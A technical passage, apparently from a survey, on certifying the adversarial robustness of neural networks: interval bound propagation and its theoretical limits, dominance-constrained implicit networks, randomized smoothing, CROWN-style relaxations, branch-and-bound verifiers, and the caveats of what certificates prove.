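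AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, reaches a certified accuracy of 65.08% at 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 28.19% on Tiny ImageNet. They call this the state of the art for ReLU networks, but they compare it with older scores for the other methods. Compared with the retuned MTL-IBP network, AD-CERT is about half a point better at 2/255, 0.1 points better at 8/255, and 2.5 points worse on Tiny ImageNet.

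Melis and colleagues also report that AD-CERT beats CC-DIST, an earlier distillation method that matches the teacher's internal features, by 5.4 points at 2/255. CC-DIST reached 59.80% in that comparison but 64.60% in its original paper, so most of the difference probably comes from the choice of teacher and settings.

SortNet, which doesn't use ReLU layers, has the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 in their comparison, 40.39%. Its architecture guarantees that no output changes by more than the largest change in the input. It also has higher clean accuracy than AD-CERT at this radius (54.84% against 53.69%), but it is far behind at 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet.

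For AD-CERT at 8/255, a strong set of attacks left 36.69% of the test images correctly classified, and the verifier certified 35.84%, so even a perfect verifier could add less than one point. The teacher classified 73.55% of unaltered images correctly and 41.99% under attack, but none of the ten images tried on it could be certified within 1,000 seconds each. Making the student certifiable lowered its accuracy relative to the teacher's by about 20 points on unaltered images and five points under attack.

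## Training networks that satisfy the dominance condition

Training never makes a feedforward network violate weighted diagonal dominance, but a single gradient step can make an implicit network's matrix $A$ violate it. Training another matrix $T$ and computing $A$ from it with a formula that guarantees dominance prevents this.

### Building dominance into the weights

Let $T$ be any square matrix, $\eta$ any list of positive weights and $\gamma$ a fixed number below 1. Write $[\eta]$ for the diagonal matrix with the entries of $\eta$, and set

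$$A = [\eta]\,T\,[\eta]^{-1} - \mathrm{diag}(|T|\mathbf 1) + \gamma I.$$

The first term rescales the off-diagonal entries of $T$. The second subtracts the sum of the absolute values in each row of $T$ from the diagonal entry in that row, and the third adds $\gamma$ to each diagonal entry.

The result always satisfies $\mu_\eta(A) \le \gamma$. Off the diagonal, $A_{ij} = (\eta_i/\eta_j)T_{ij}$, so $(\eta_j/\eta_i)|A_{ij}| = |T_{ij}|$ and the weights cancel. Row $i$ of the matrix measure is then

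$$A_{ii} + \sum_{j\ne i}\frac{\eta_j}{\eta_i}|A_{ij}| = \Bigl(T_{ii} - \sum_j|T_{ij}| + \gamma\Bigr) + \sum_{j\ne i}|T_{ij}| = \gamma + T_{ii} - |T_{ii}| \;\le\; \gamma.$$

The formula also leaves nothing out. Given any $A$ with $\mu_\eta(A) \le \gamma$, choose

$$T_{ij} = \frac{\eta_j}{\eta_i}A_{ij} \quad (j \ne i), \qquad T_{ii} = \frac12\Bigl(A_{ii} + \sum_{j\ne i}\frac{\eta_j}{\eta_i}|A_{ij}| - \gamma\Bigr).$$

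Here $T_{ii}$ is never positive, so $T_{ii} - |T_{ii}| = 2T_{ii}$, and the formula returns $A$. Jafarpour and colleagues proved both directions for equal weights $\eta$.

For example, take $\gamma = 0$, $\eta = (2, 1)$ and

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -2 \\ 1 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & -4 \\ 0.5 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first row of the measure is $-2 + \tfrac12\cdot 4 = 0$ and the second is $-2 + 2\cdot 0.5 = -1$, so $\mu_\eta(A) = 0$.

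In their 2022 review, Jafarpour and colleagues reverse the rescaling, printing it as $[\eta]^{-1}T[\eta]$. In this example, the off-diagonal entries of $A$ would then be $-1$ and $2$, and the measure for $\eta = (2, 1)$ would be $-2 + 2\cdot 2 = 2$, which violates dominance. That matrix satisfies the condition for the reciprocal weights $(\tfrac12, 1)$, so the network would still have a fixed point despite the misprint, but a program that uses $\eta$ to calculate a Lipschitz bound would get the wrong number.

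If $T_{ii}$ is positive, it cancels out of the formula for $A_{ii}$, so its gradient is zero and gradient descent doesn't change it. Row $i$ of the measure then stays at exactly $\gamma$. This happens to about half of the rows when the starting values are drawn from a distribution symmetric around zero.

The same scheme works for convolutional layers. If $T$ is a convolution that wraps around the edges of the image, its absolute row sums are equal at all positions in a channel. If the weights $\eta$ are also equal, subtracting these sums from the diagonal leaves a convolution.

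### What the condition restricts

For ReLU networks, the formula amounts to a simple normalization. Take equal weights $\eta$ and solve each self-connection exactly, as in the comparison with plain interval iteration. The connections between different nodes become

$$K_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{1 - A_{ii}} = \frac{T_{ij}}{1 - \gamma + \sum_{k\ne i}|T_{ik}| + |T_{ii}| - T_{ii}}.$$

Each node's incoming connections are thus divided by a number larger than their total strength, so every row sum of $|K|$ is below 1.

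Unequal weights $\eta$ do not let a ReLU network compute anything new, because the change of units described earlier turns the network into one with equal weights and the same output box. Learning $\eta$ can still change the path that gradient descent takes, and the equivalence does not hold for activations such as the hyperbolic tangent.

The choice of $\gamma$ doesn't limit what a ReLU network can compute either. If the connections into a node from other nodes have total strength $k < 1$ and the node has no self-connection, we can multiply its incoming weights and bias by $1/(1-k)$ and add a self-connection of $-k/(1-k)$. The node's value stays the same, but the measure for its row falls from $k$ to 0. For $k = 0.9$, the other weights grow tenfold and the self-connection is $-9$. Experiments often require $\mu_\eta(A) \le 0$, which therefore allows fewer matrices than dominance does but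 still allows every function that a ReLU network with dominance can compute.

Dominance and the older row-sum condition therefore describe the same ReLU functions, although dominance allows many more matrices. Davydov and colleagues object that the conditions needed for plain interval iteration limit the expressivity of the resulting models. For ReLU networks, the objection holds for the matrices that the row-sum condition allows, but not for the functions that the networks compute. Any benefit of dominance must come from how training moves through the weights, or from how far a program stays from the limit of 1.

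Accuracy measurements are consistent with this. Jafarpour and colleagues trained implicit networks with 100 ReLU nodes on MNIST for ten passes through the data, without certified training. Over five runs, the best accuracy averaged 97.72% with $\mu_\infty(A) \le 0.95$, 97.62% with Winston and Kolter's Euclidean condition and 97.21% with row sums of at most 0.95. The Euclidean condition allows inhibitory loops that dominance rules out, but this made no visible difference to accuracy on this easy task.

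### The embedded fixed point in the loss

Certified training uses the same kind of loss as for feedforward networks, a mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss at the margin bounds. The margin bounds now come from the embedded fixed point:

$$L_j = (C_t - C_j)^+\,\underline z^* + (C_t - C_j)^-\,\overline z^* + c_t - c_j.$$

The program finds $\underline z^*$ and $\overline z^*$ for each training image by averaged iteration. Differentiating the fixed-point equation then gives the gradient without storing every step of the iteration, which backpropagating through the steps would require.

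Stack both bounds into one vector $Z$, so that the embedded equation reads $Z = \Phi(EZ + s)$. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of the activation slopes $\theta_i$ at the solution, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $Z$. A small change $dE$ in the weights changes the solution by

$$dZ = (I - DE)^{-1}D\,(dE)\,Z.$$

The program solves the linear equation

$$p = g + E^\top D\,p,$$

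and the derivative of the loss with respect to $E_{ij}$ is $\theta_i p_i Z_j$. From there, the ordinary chain rule leads back to $T$ and $\eta$.

Dominance guarantees that this backward equation has exactly one solution. Multiplying the rows of $E$ by slopes between 0 and 1 can't raise the measure above $\mu_+$, so $I - DE$ is invertible. The averaged iteration also converges for the backward equation, with the same step limit and at least the same rate, because its matrix is the transpose of the forward iteration's. Jafarpour and colleagues use this argument for the original network, and it applies here because $E$ has the same measure and diagonal as $A$.

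A less demanding alternative adds a multiple of the Lipschitz bound $L_\eta$ to the ordinary loss. In the 2022 review by Jafarpour and colleagues, one pass through the MNIST training images took 9.8 seconds with this penalty and 23.9 seconds with the embedded network. Training with the embedded network produced more accurate and more robust classifiers.

### Implicit against feedforward networks

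Davydov and colleagues compared implicit networks trained in this way with feedforward networks trained with IBP. The implicit networks had 100 ReLU nodes and 89,710 trainable parameters, with $\mu_\eta(A) \le 0$. The feedforward networks had hidden layers of 100, 75, 50, 40 and 25 nodes and 93,200 parameters. Davydov and colleagues trained five networks of each kind with certified training and five without, all for 40 passes over MNIST. In certified training, they used the ordinary loss alone for the first ten passes, then raised the radius to 0.1 and the weight of the certified loss to 75% over the next ten.

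At radius 0.1, certified accuracy averaged 83.13% for the implicit networks and 79.26% for the feedforward ones. Under a PGD attack, the implicit networks trained on the embedded bounds kept 85.84% accuracy, so their true robust accuracy lies between 83.1% and 85.8%, and loose bounds lower the certified figure by at most 2.7 points. Training on the embedded bounds clearly helps, since implicit networks with ordinary training kept only 8.04% accuracy under attack, and Jafarpour and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 0% for such a network.

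Davydov and colleagues also conclude that robustly trained implicit networks are more robust than comparably trained feedforward ones. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because matching the number of parameters left the feedforward networks deep and narrow, and both properties make it harder to keep interval bounds tight. In the feedforward networks, the whole image passes through a layer of 25 nodes before reaching the logits, while in the implicit network all 100 nodes are connected directly to both the image and the logits.

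The comparison lacks a feedforward network with one wide hidden layer. With 117 hidden nodes, such a network would have 93,025 parameters, almost the same number as the network that Davydov and colleagues used. It would also be an implicit network with $A = 0$, which satisfies $\mu_\eta(A) \le 0$. Without this control, we can't tell whether the four-point difference comes from the feedback connections or from the shape of the baseline.

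The baseline is also far below what feedforward networks can do. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues had already certified about 98% of MNIST test images at radius 0.1 with IBP-trained convolutional networks, compared with 83% for the implicit networks. This gap doesn't show that feedback is harmful, because convolutions are well suited to images.

Li and colleagues argue for implicit networks on theoretical grounds. They reason that ordinary networks need many layers to represent complicated functions, but that depth makes certified training harder. An equilibrium model might avoid this conflict by replacing the stack of layers with one equation. But on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, their CerDEQ model reached a certified accuracy of 35.28%, almost the same as the feedforward networks of Shi and colleagues and of Kaulen and colleagues. So far, implicit networks can match feedforward ones in certified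 accuracy but have not been shown to do better.

### Other certificates for equilibrium models

Researchers have also certified equilibrium models without using the dominance condition. Of these methods, Wei and Kolter's is the closest to ordinary IBP. It uses a layer called IBP-MonDEQ, whose weights have the form that their interval equation requires.

A tighter but much slower method works on models that satisfy only the Euclidean condition. Chen, Magron and colleagues (2021), in *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification*, describe each ReLU exactly by polynomial conditions. The equation $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(v)$ holds if and only if

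$$z(z - v) = 0, \qquad z \ge v, \qquad z \ge 0.$$

Finding the smallest margin under these conditions is a hard non-convex problem. Chen and colleagues relax it to a semidefinite program, a convex problem over matrices, whose optimal value is a lower bound on the margin. This program can keep relations between nodes that a box discards.

The experiments tested three versions on the first 100 MNIST test images, using a network with 87 hidden nodes. The first version bounds each margin directly, so it solves up to nine programs per image. The second encloses all possible outputs in an ellipsoid, and the third computes one Lipschitz constant for the whole network.

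| Method | Certified at 0.01 | At 0.05 | At 0.1 | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct margin bounds | 99% | 24% | 0% | 1,350 s per image |
| Ellipsoid | 92% | 0% | 0% | 500 s per image |
| Lipschitz constant | 24% | 0% | 0% | 1,500 s in total |
| Accuracy under PGD | 99% | 82% | 15% | – |

The network itself causes most of the failure at 0.1, since PGD broke 84 of the 99 correctly classified images. Chen and colleagues used a network without certified training, so we can't compare the two bounding methods by setting their 0% against the 83% of Davydov and colleagues. At 0.05, however, 58% of the images were neither certified nor broken, even with this method. Certifying one image with the embedded network takes about a millisecond on a GPU, while the direct margin bounds took more than 20 minutes on a laptop.

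*Effective Certification of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models* (Müller, 2021) proposes a faster verifier for the same kind of model. The verifier applies the solver's steps to whole sets of hidden states, using a convex relaxation that makes it easy to check whether one set contains another.

Randomized smoothing places no condition on the weights, but it certifies a smoothed classifier instead of the network itself. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the class that the network chooses most often. If the network chooses that class with probability at least $p > \tfrac12$ under noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the smoothed classifier returns the same class for all inputs within a Euclidean distance of $\sigma\Phi_N^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi_N$ is the normal distribution function. A program can only estimate $p$ by sampling, so the certificate has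 a small probability of being wrong.

Smoothing an equilibrium model requires solving a fixed-point equation for every noisy copy of an image. *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing* (Gao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) used 10,000 copies per image and a failure probability of 0.1%. Standard smoothing took 12.9 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 88 seconds per ImageNet image. Gao, Hou and colleagues reduced this time by starting the solver for each copy from the solution for an earlier one, so the solver can take three steps instead of 30 on CIFAR-10.

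Reusing solutions makes the samples depend on one another, which invalidates the usual statistical guarantee. Gao and colleagues therefore rerun some of the samples with the full solver. They use the results to estimate an upper bound on the share of the winning class's votes that the full solver would change, and discard that share. With three steps, their larger CIFAR-10 model took 2.55 seconds per image and had a certified accuracy of 45% at Euclidean radius 0.5, the same as standard smoothing. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 1 was 33%, again unchanged, and the time fell to 27 seconds.

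To compare these radii with boxes, we need the Euclidean distance from a box's center to its corners. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so for a box with radius 8/255 this distance is $\sqrt{3072}\cdot 8/255 \approx 1.74$. The same model certified only 11% of the images at radius 1.5, so it would certify at most 11% over the box, compared with about 35% for networks trained on interval bounds. At 2/255 the distance is 0.43, and the 45% that the model certified at radius 0.5 is closer to the 56% that IBP training reached. Smoothing is most useful for large images and for models that can't satisfy dominance, but interval methods do better for boxes with many coordinates.

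Two papers from 2026 address the fixed point rather than robustness. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* redesigns an image classifier so that its map is a contraction in the Euclidean norm. One change is to stop dividing by the standard deviation during normalization, because that division can magnify a difference by a factor of more than 300. Training and inference became up to 4.75 times faster on CIFAR-10, with a minor loss of accuracy. *Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks* (Borisevich, 2026) doesn't require contraction and allows several equilibria. Its method follows one chosen equilibrium as the input changes, even past points where two equilibria merge and no contraction condition can hold. The certificates guarantee that a program has computed the intended equilibrium to a given accuracy, but not that the class is constant over a box.

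Control theorists, including Davydov (2025) and Harapanahalli and colleagues (2026), have since applied contraction and interval bounds together to neural network controllers. A controller acts on a physical system whose state feeds back into the controller, so the two form a loop much like an implicit network. Interval bounds can enclose the derivatives of this loop over a region of states. If the resulting matrix measure is negative throughout a region that the system can't leave, any two trajectories there approach each other, so the effects of small disturbances fade.

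## What interval bounds cannot prove, and what fills the gap

Certified training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Theorems published since 2019 show that accurate networks certifiable with interval bounds exist, but training doesn't find them. However, IBP can never completely certify some very small classification tasks.

### Nearly exact bounds are always possible

Let $f$ be a continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and write $g^\sharp(B)$ for the interval that IBP computes for the output of a network $g$ on a box $B$. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that for every tolerance $\delta > 0$ there is a ReLU network $g$ such that, for every box $B$ in the set,

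$$\bigl[\min_B f + \delta,\ \max_B f - \delta\bigr] \subseteq g^\sharp(B) \subseteq \bigl[\min_B f - \delta,\ \max_B f + \delta\bigr].$$

For boxes that contain a single point, this result is the classical universal approximation theorem, which states that networks can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely. Two networks can compute the same function and still have different interval bounds, so the classical theorem is not enough for larger boxes. Baader and colleagues give two networks for a function that falls from 1 to 0 as its input rises from 0 to 1. On the box $[0, 1]$, IBP returns the exact range $[0, 1]$ for one network and $[0, 1.5]$ for the other.

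The proof cuts the graph of $f$ into horizontal slices of height $\delta/2$ and builds a subnetwork for each slice. The subnetwork's IBP interval always lies within $[0, 1]$. It is exactly 1 on any box where $f$ stays at least $\delta/2$ above the slice, and exactly 0 on any box where $f$ stays at least $\delta/2$ below it. The full network multiplies these outputs by $\delta/2$ and adds them to the minimum of $f$. If the smallest value of $f$ on a box is $p$, every slice whose top is no higher than $p - \delta/2$ contributes its full height. These slices reach above $p - \delta$, because otherwise the next slice would count too, so the lower bound is above $p - \delta$. By the same reasoning, the upper bound is less than $\delta$ above the largest value of $f$ on the box.

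Each subnetwork is a sum of bumps on a fine grid. A bump equals 1 on one rectangle of the grid and falls to 0 before the neighbouring grid points. The construction needs bumps for large rectangles as well as for single cells. If only single cells had bumps, then for a box straddling two cells IBP would give both bumps the interval $[0, 1]$, and the lower bound of their sum would be 0. With a bump for the rectangle covering both cells, one term is 1 and the others can't be negative, so clipping the sum at 1 gives exactly 1.

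This makes the network enormous. For a 784-pixel digit image, a grid with only three brightness levels per pixel has $3^{784}$ rectangles, and the construction may need a large share of them.

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended the theorem to almost every activation function in use. The proof requires only that copies of the activation function can be combined into an increasing function with a finite limit on each side. For ReLU, one such combination is $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x))$, which has limits 0 and 1. Multiplying the input of such a function by a large factor makes it approximate a sudden step, and the proof builds the bumps from these steps.

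They also state a consequence for classifiers. Suppose a continuous classifier is robust on the balls of radius $\varepsilon$ around a finite set of inputs, and its output never equals the decision threshold there. The output then keeps some minimum distance from the threshold, and choosing $\delta$ below that distance gives a network that agrees with the classifier on every ball and that IBP certifies there. Such a classifier exists whenever balls of different classes don't touch. So for any finite set of images and any radius below half the distance between the closest images of different classes, some network reaches 100% certified accuracy on that set with plain IBP, though this implies nothing about its accuracy on new images.

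The bounds can even be exact in floating-point arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee et al., 2025) proves that, for any target function rounded to floating-point numbers, some network has IBP bounds equal to the rounded function's smallest and largest values on every box within $[-1, 1]^d$. This works even with the identity as the activation, because rounding makes the network nonlinear. The networks add numbers in a fixed order, so hardware that reorders additions can still invalidate the bounds.

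### Finding such a network is hard

Wang and colleagues also asked how hard it is to approximate the range of a given network with inputs in $[0,1]^m$ and outputs in $[0,1]$. If the tolerance $\delta$ is ½ or more, answering ½ for both bounds always works. For any smaller tolerance, the problem is NP-hard and coNP-hard. They prove this by turning a 3SAT formula into a network whose largest output is above $\tfrac12 + \delta$ if the formula has a solution and at most $\tfrac12 - \delta$ if it has none. Estimating the largest output to within $\delta$ is therefore enough to tell whether the formula has a solution.

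Suppose a fast program could convert every network into one that computes nearly the same function with nearly exact interval bounds. Running IBP on the converted network would approximate the range of the original, so the program would give a fast way to decide 3SAT. Certified training doesn't face quite this problem, because it can change the function as well as the weights that represent it.

### Three points that IBP cannot fully certify

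Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, consider a network with one input that classifies by the sign of its output. The point 0 is in the positive class, and $-2$ and 2 are in the negative class. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier can be robust around all three at every radius below 1, and some ReLU networks are. But for every ReLU network, whatever its size or shape, there is a radius below 1 at which IBP fails to certify at least one of the three points.

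To see why, suppose such a network existed. Its output would be positive between $-1$ and 1 and negative just outside, so it would be 0 at both $-1$ and 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that when a ReLU network has the same output at two inputs, the IBP interval contains that output on some box strictly inside the one the two inputs span. So there is a box $[a, b]$ with $-1 < a \le b < 1$ on which IBP can't exclude the output 0. That box lies in a ball around 0 with radius below 1, so IBP can't certify that ball.

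The loss is easiest to see where the network adds two values. If two different pairs of values have the same sum, their midpoint has that sum too, and it lies strictly inside the box they span. IBP counts the midpoint as possible even if no input produces it, and still does so when the input box shrinks slightly. The full proof uses induction over the network's operations.

This result is compatible with the approximation theorem, which allows an error of $\delta$. A network with two hidden layers shows how close IBP can get. Let

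$$S(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x + \tfrac12)\bigr),$$

which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from $-\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac12$ and is constant elsewhere. Classify $u$ by the sign of

$$S(k(u+1)) - S(k(u-1)) - \tfrac12$$

for some large $k$. IBP bounds each $S$ exactly, because $S$ is a single chain of nodes. On the ball of radius $r$ around 0, with $r$ close to 1, the first term is at least $\tfrac12 + k(1-r)$ and the second is at most $\tfrac12 - k(1-r)$. The lower bound on the output is therefore $2k(1-r) - \tfrac12$, which is positive when $r < 1 - 1/(4k)$. With $k = 25$, IBP certifies every radius below 0.99 around 0 and every radius below 1 around the other two points. Raising $k$ moves the limit of 0.99 closer to 1, but it never gets there.

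One hidden layer is not always enough. Mirman and colleagues also study longer rows of points, 2 apart and with alternating classes, at which the output must be exactly 1 or $-1$. With at least $\lceil 2/\alpha \rceil + 5$ points, IBP can't certify radius $\alpha$ around all of them for any network with one hidden layer. For $\alpha = \tfrac12$, nine points are enough. In such a network, a ReLU that switches on stays on to one end of the row. The output has to keep changing direction, so many ReLUs are on near an end. Their slopes nearly cancel in the output, but the magnitudes of those slopes add up in the interval bounds. Two hidden layers avoid this because each $S$ is constant away from its own step and adds no width there.

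Mirman and colleagues' theorems do not explain the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy, though the paper presents them as evidence that the gap is built into interval analysis. The three-point theorem only rules out certification all the way to where the balls touch. At any smaller radius, there is a network that IBP certifies on the whole data set, and tests of certified accuracy use one fixed radius. The gap must have other causes, such as the size of the networks, the training, or the difficulty of classifying new images robustly.

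### Linear bounds on an uncertain neuron

When the interval test fails on a given network, a verifier can try tighter bounds. These differ from IBP in how they treat an unstable ReLU, one whose input $v$ has a lower bound $l < 0$ and an upper bound $h > 0$, so that the node may be on or off. CROWN encloses the node's output between two lines:

$$\lambda v \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(v) \;\le\; \frac{h\,(v - l)}{h - l}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

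The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The usual choice for the lower line is $\lambda = 1$ if $h > -l$ and $\lambda = 0$ otherwise, which minimizes the area between the lines.

Consider the margin

$$m = 1.2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(u_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(u_1 - u_2)$$

on the box where both inputs range over $[0, 1]$. The first node is always on, so $m = 1.2 - \max(u_1, u_2)$. The smallest margin is 0.2, and the answer is safe.

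IBP gives each node an upper bound of 1, so its lower bound on the margin is $-0.8$. For CROWN, the unstable node's input $v = u_1 - u_2$ lies in $[-1, 1]$, and the upper line is $\tfrac12(v + 1)$. Substituting it gives

$$m \;\ge\; 1.2 - u_2 - \tfrac12(u_1 - u_2 + 1) \;=\; 0.7 - \tfrac12 u_1 - \tfrac12 u_2 \;\ge\; -0.3.$$

CROWN's bound is closer because half of $u_2$ cancels between the two nodes. CROWN does not improve the bound on the unstable node alone, since IBP's interval $[0, 1]$ is already exact. Linear bounds help only when the node's output is combined with another term that depends on the same inputs.

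For the toy margin $1.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(u) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-u)$ at radius 1, CROWN bounds the two ReLUs above by the lines $\tfrac12(u + 1)$ and $\tfrac12(-u + 1)$. The $u$ terms cancel and the lines sum to 1, so CROWN gives the exact minimum of 0.5, while IBP gives $-0.5$.

As CROWN works back from the margin through a deeper network, it replaces each unstable ReLU with its lower line if its coefficient is positive and its upper line if the coefficient is negative. Once only the inputs remain, it evaluates the expression at the worst corner of the input box. The resulting bound is sound because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, a relaxation may add activations that no input can produce but must never exclude a real one.

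### Why tighter relaxations are not enough

The tightest convex description of a single unstable ReLU is a triangle, which uses the lower lines $0$ and $v$ together with CROWN's upper line. It doesn't improve the bound in the example, because the loss of precision there comes from the upper line. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that every finite ReLU network that computes $\max(u_1, u_2)$ has inexact triangle bounds on some box.

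The proof considers a neighbourhood of a point where $u_1 = u_2$, small enough that each ReLU either doesn't switch or switches exactly on the line $u_1 = u_2$. There the network reduces to a linear function plus one multiple of $\mathrm{ReLU}(u_1 - u_2)$, without loosening the triangle bounds. The only function of this form that equals the maximum is $u_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(u_1 - u_2)$, and its triangle upper bound on the unit box is 1.5 instead of 1. Yet the exact range is easy to compute directly, because the maximum increases with both inputs and only needs to be evaluated at two corners of the box.

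*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) studies relaxations that relate several nodes in a layer to one another. Such a relaxation can use the bound $\mathrm{ReLU}(u_1 - u_2) \le 1 - u_2$, which holds on the unit box. In the example, this gives $m \ge 1.2 - u_2 - (1 - u_2) = 0.2$, the exact minimum.

The table lists the classes of piecewise linear functions for which some ReLU network has exact bounds on every box.

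| Relaxation | One input, increasing or decreasing | One input, convex | One input, any | Maximum of two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | yes | not all | not all | no |
| CROWN with a fixed lower slope | yes | yes | left open | no |
| Triangle | yes | yes | left open | no |
| Several nodes jointly | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The absolute value is a convex function that IBP can't bound exactly, because it takes the same value at $-1$ and 1.

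Even the strongest relaxations in the table fail on some networks. Mao and colleagues construct a network whose first hidden layer $z$ can be $(2, 0)$ or $(0, 2)$ but never $(1, 1)$, and whose output is $|z_1 - 1| + |z_2 - 1|$. The smallest output is 1. But every convex set that contains $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ also contains their midpoint $(1, 1)$, where the output would be 0. So no convex relaxation that treats one layer at a time can prove a lower bound above 0, and scaling up the output makes the error arbitrarily large.

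Relaxations that span several layers would connect the two parts of this network, but inserting enough layers that only copy their input separates the parts again. Mao and colleagues prove that, for any fixed fraction below 100%, a relaxation spanning that fraction of the layers still has arbitrarily large errors on some networks. They formalized their proofs in Lean.

Every ReLU network provably has an equivalent network with exact multi-neuron bounds. The construction appends layers that clip the output at its true minimum and maximum, so using it requires already knowing the values that the analysis is meant to compute.

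### Branch and bound

Branch and bound gets around the limits of convex relaxations by splitting the problem into cases. In the example, it splits on the unstable node. If $u_1 \ge u_2$, the node is on and $m = 1.2 - u_1 \ge 0.2$. If $u_1 \le u_2$, it is off and $m = 1.2 - u_2 \ge 0.2$. Both lower bounds are positive, so one split certifies an answer that IBP and CROWN could not.

The verifier first bounds the margins for the whole box and stops if the bounds are positive. Otherwise it picks an unstable node and creates two subproblems, one with the node on and one with it off. It bounds each subproblem, closes those with positive bounds and splits the rest. If it finds an input with a negative margin, it has a counterexample. Once every node in a subproblem is fixed, only a linear program remains. The number of subproblems can grow exponentially, but good bounds close most of them early.

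*Iterated Narrow Networks* lists $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN among the complete verifiers that decide robustness questions. The $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in the verifier's name are two sets of adjustable numbers. The $\alpha$ values are the slopes of the lower lines, called $\lambda$ above. Any slope from 0 to 1 is valid, so the program can use gradient steps to adjust the slopes and raise the bound.

The numbers $\beta$ bring the split constraints into the bound. Take the margin $0.5 + \mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ with $u$ in $[-1, 1]$. In the subproblem where the node is on, the margin is $0.5 + u$ and only inputs with $u \ge 0$ are included. Minimizing over the whole box ignores that constraint and gives $-0.5$. Subtracting $\beta u$ with $\beta \ge 0$ never raises the margin when $u \ge 0$, so a lower bound on $0.5 + u - \beta u$ over the whole box is also valid for the subproblem. With $\beta = 1$, this expression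 equals 0.5 for every $u$, which is the subproblem's exact minimum.

Tighter relaxations can reduce the number of splits. Mao and colleagues prove that the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more subproblems in the worst case than a single-neuron one. In one of their examples, it needs exponentially fewer subproblems and exponentially less running time than CROWN's bounds. On other networks, the extra computation for each subproblem may outweigh the savings. MN-BaB, a 2022 verifier that researchers have used to evaluate certified training, is named for its multi-neuron constraints, although Mao and colleagues write that all existing branch-and-bound verifiers use single-neuron relaxations.

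### What complete verification costs

IBP needs about two runs of the network per image, while a complete verifier may run until it reaches its time limit. At the limit of 300 seconds per image that Kaulen and colleagues used, checking 10,000 images could take up to 833 hours for a single network. The total depends heavily on how many images are hard, because the verifier spends the full 300 seconds on each image it cannot decide. A shorter limit saves the most time on those images but may lose certificates that the verifier would have found later.

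Kaulen and colleagues therefore could not run complete verification on every combination of training settings they tried, so they guided the search with certified accuracy from an incomplete verifier that needs little compute.

As the MTL-IBP scores on CIFAR-10 showed, complete verification can gain many certificates at radius 2/255 and very few at 8/255.

Verifiers compete each year in VNN-COMP, which uses common file formats for networks and for the properties to prove. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams competed that year on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. The teams had to choose their tools' parameters before the organizers published the final test sets, and the tools ran on hardware of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International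 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the organizers of the next round, held in Lisbon, ran all tools themselves on standard cloud machines.

Verification is harder when a network runs repeatedly, as it does when controlling a machine. *Iterated Narrow Networks* shows that the difficulty grows with depth or with the number of repetitions, even when the network is only four nodes wide. If the number of repetitions is unlimited, no algorithm can answer the verification question in every case.

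### What a valid certificate leaves open

A certificate covers only the changes inside its ball. A person would hardly notice a digit shifting by one pixel, but the shift can turn a black pixel at the edge of a stroke white, a brightness change of 1, which is about 32 times the common radius of 8/255. Cullen and colleagues note that certificates based on such distances are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts. They also list other kinds of attack, such as planting hidden behaviour in a model during training or stealing the model.

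Cullen and colleagues' main argument is that when nobody knows an input's true class, a certificate can't show whether someone has attacked the input. It shows only that the classifier's answer is constant within the certified radius, so an adversarial example can have one too. In the three-point network, for example, an attacker who moves the input from 0 to 2 gets the wrong class, and IBP certifies that class at every radius below 1. A classifier that always returns the same class has a certificate everywhere, however often it is wrong. Research papers usually describe the certified radius as a safe distance from the nearest adversarial example, but this assumes that the input is unaltered and the answer correct.

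A certificate can show that an attack did not change the classifier's answer. If an attacker can change each coordinate by at most $\varepsilon$, the original input lies within $\varepsilon$ of the input the classifier receives. A certificate of radius $\varepsilon$ at the received input then covers the original, so both get the same answer. Cullen and colleagues accept that the answer stays constant against such an attacker, but object that it may still be wrong. The certificate's usefulness therefore depends on whether real attackers stay within $\varepsilon$, and an attacker who can replace the whole image does not have to.

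Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may help attackers, because attackers don't need to search inside a certified ball. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. For IBP, this precaution helps only if the weights are secret too, since anyone who has them can compute the bounds.

Cullen and colleagues also worry that people who hear the word "guaranteed" will neglect other defences. In their view, the only reliable information a deployed system gets from certification is that an input has no certificate. With IBP, even this is a weak warning, because loose bounds also make the test fail on safe answers.
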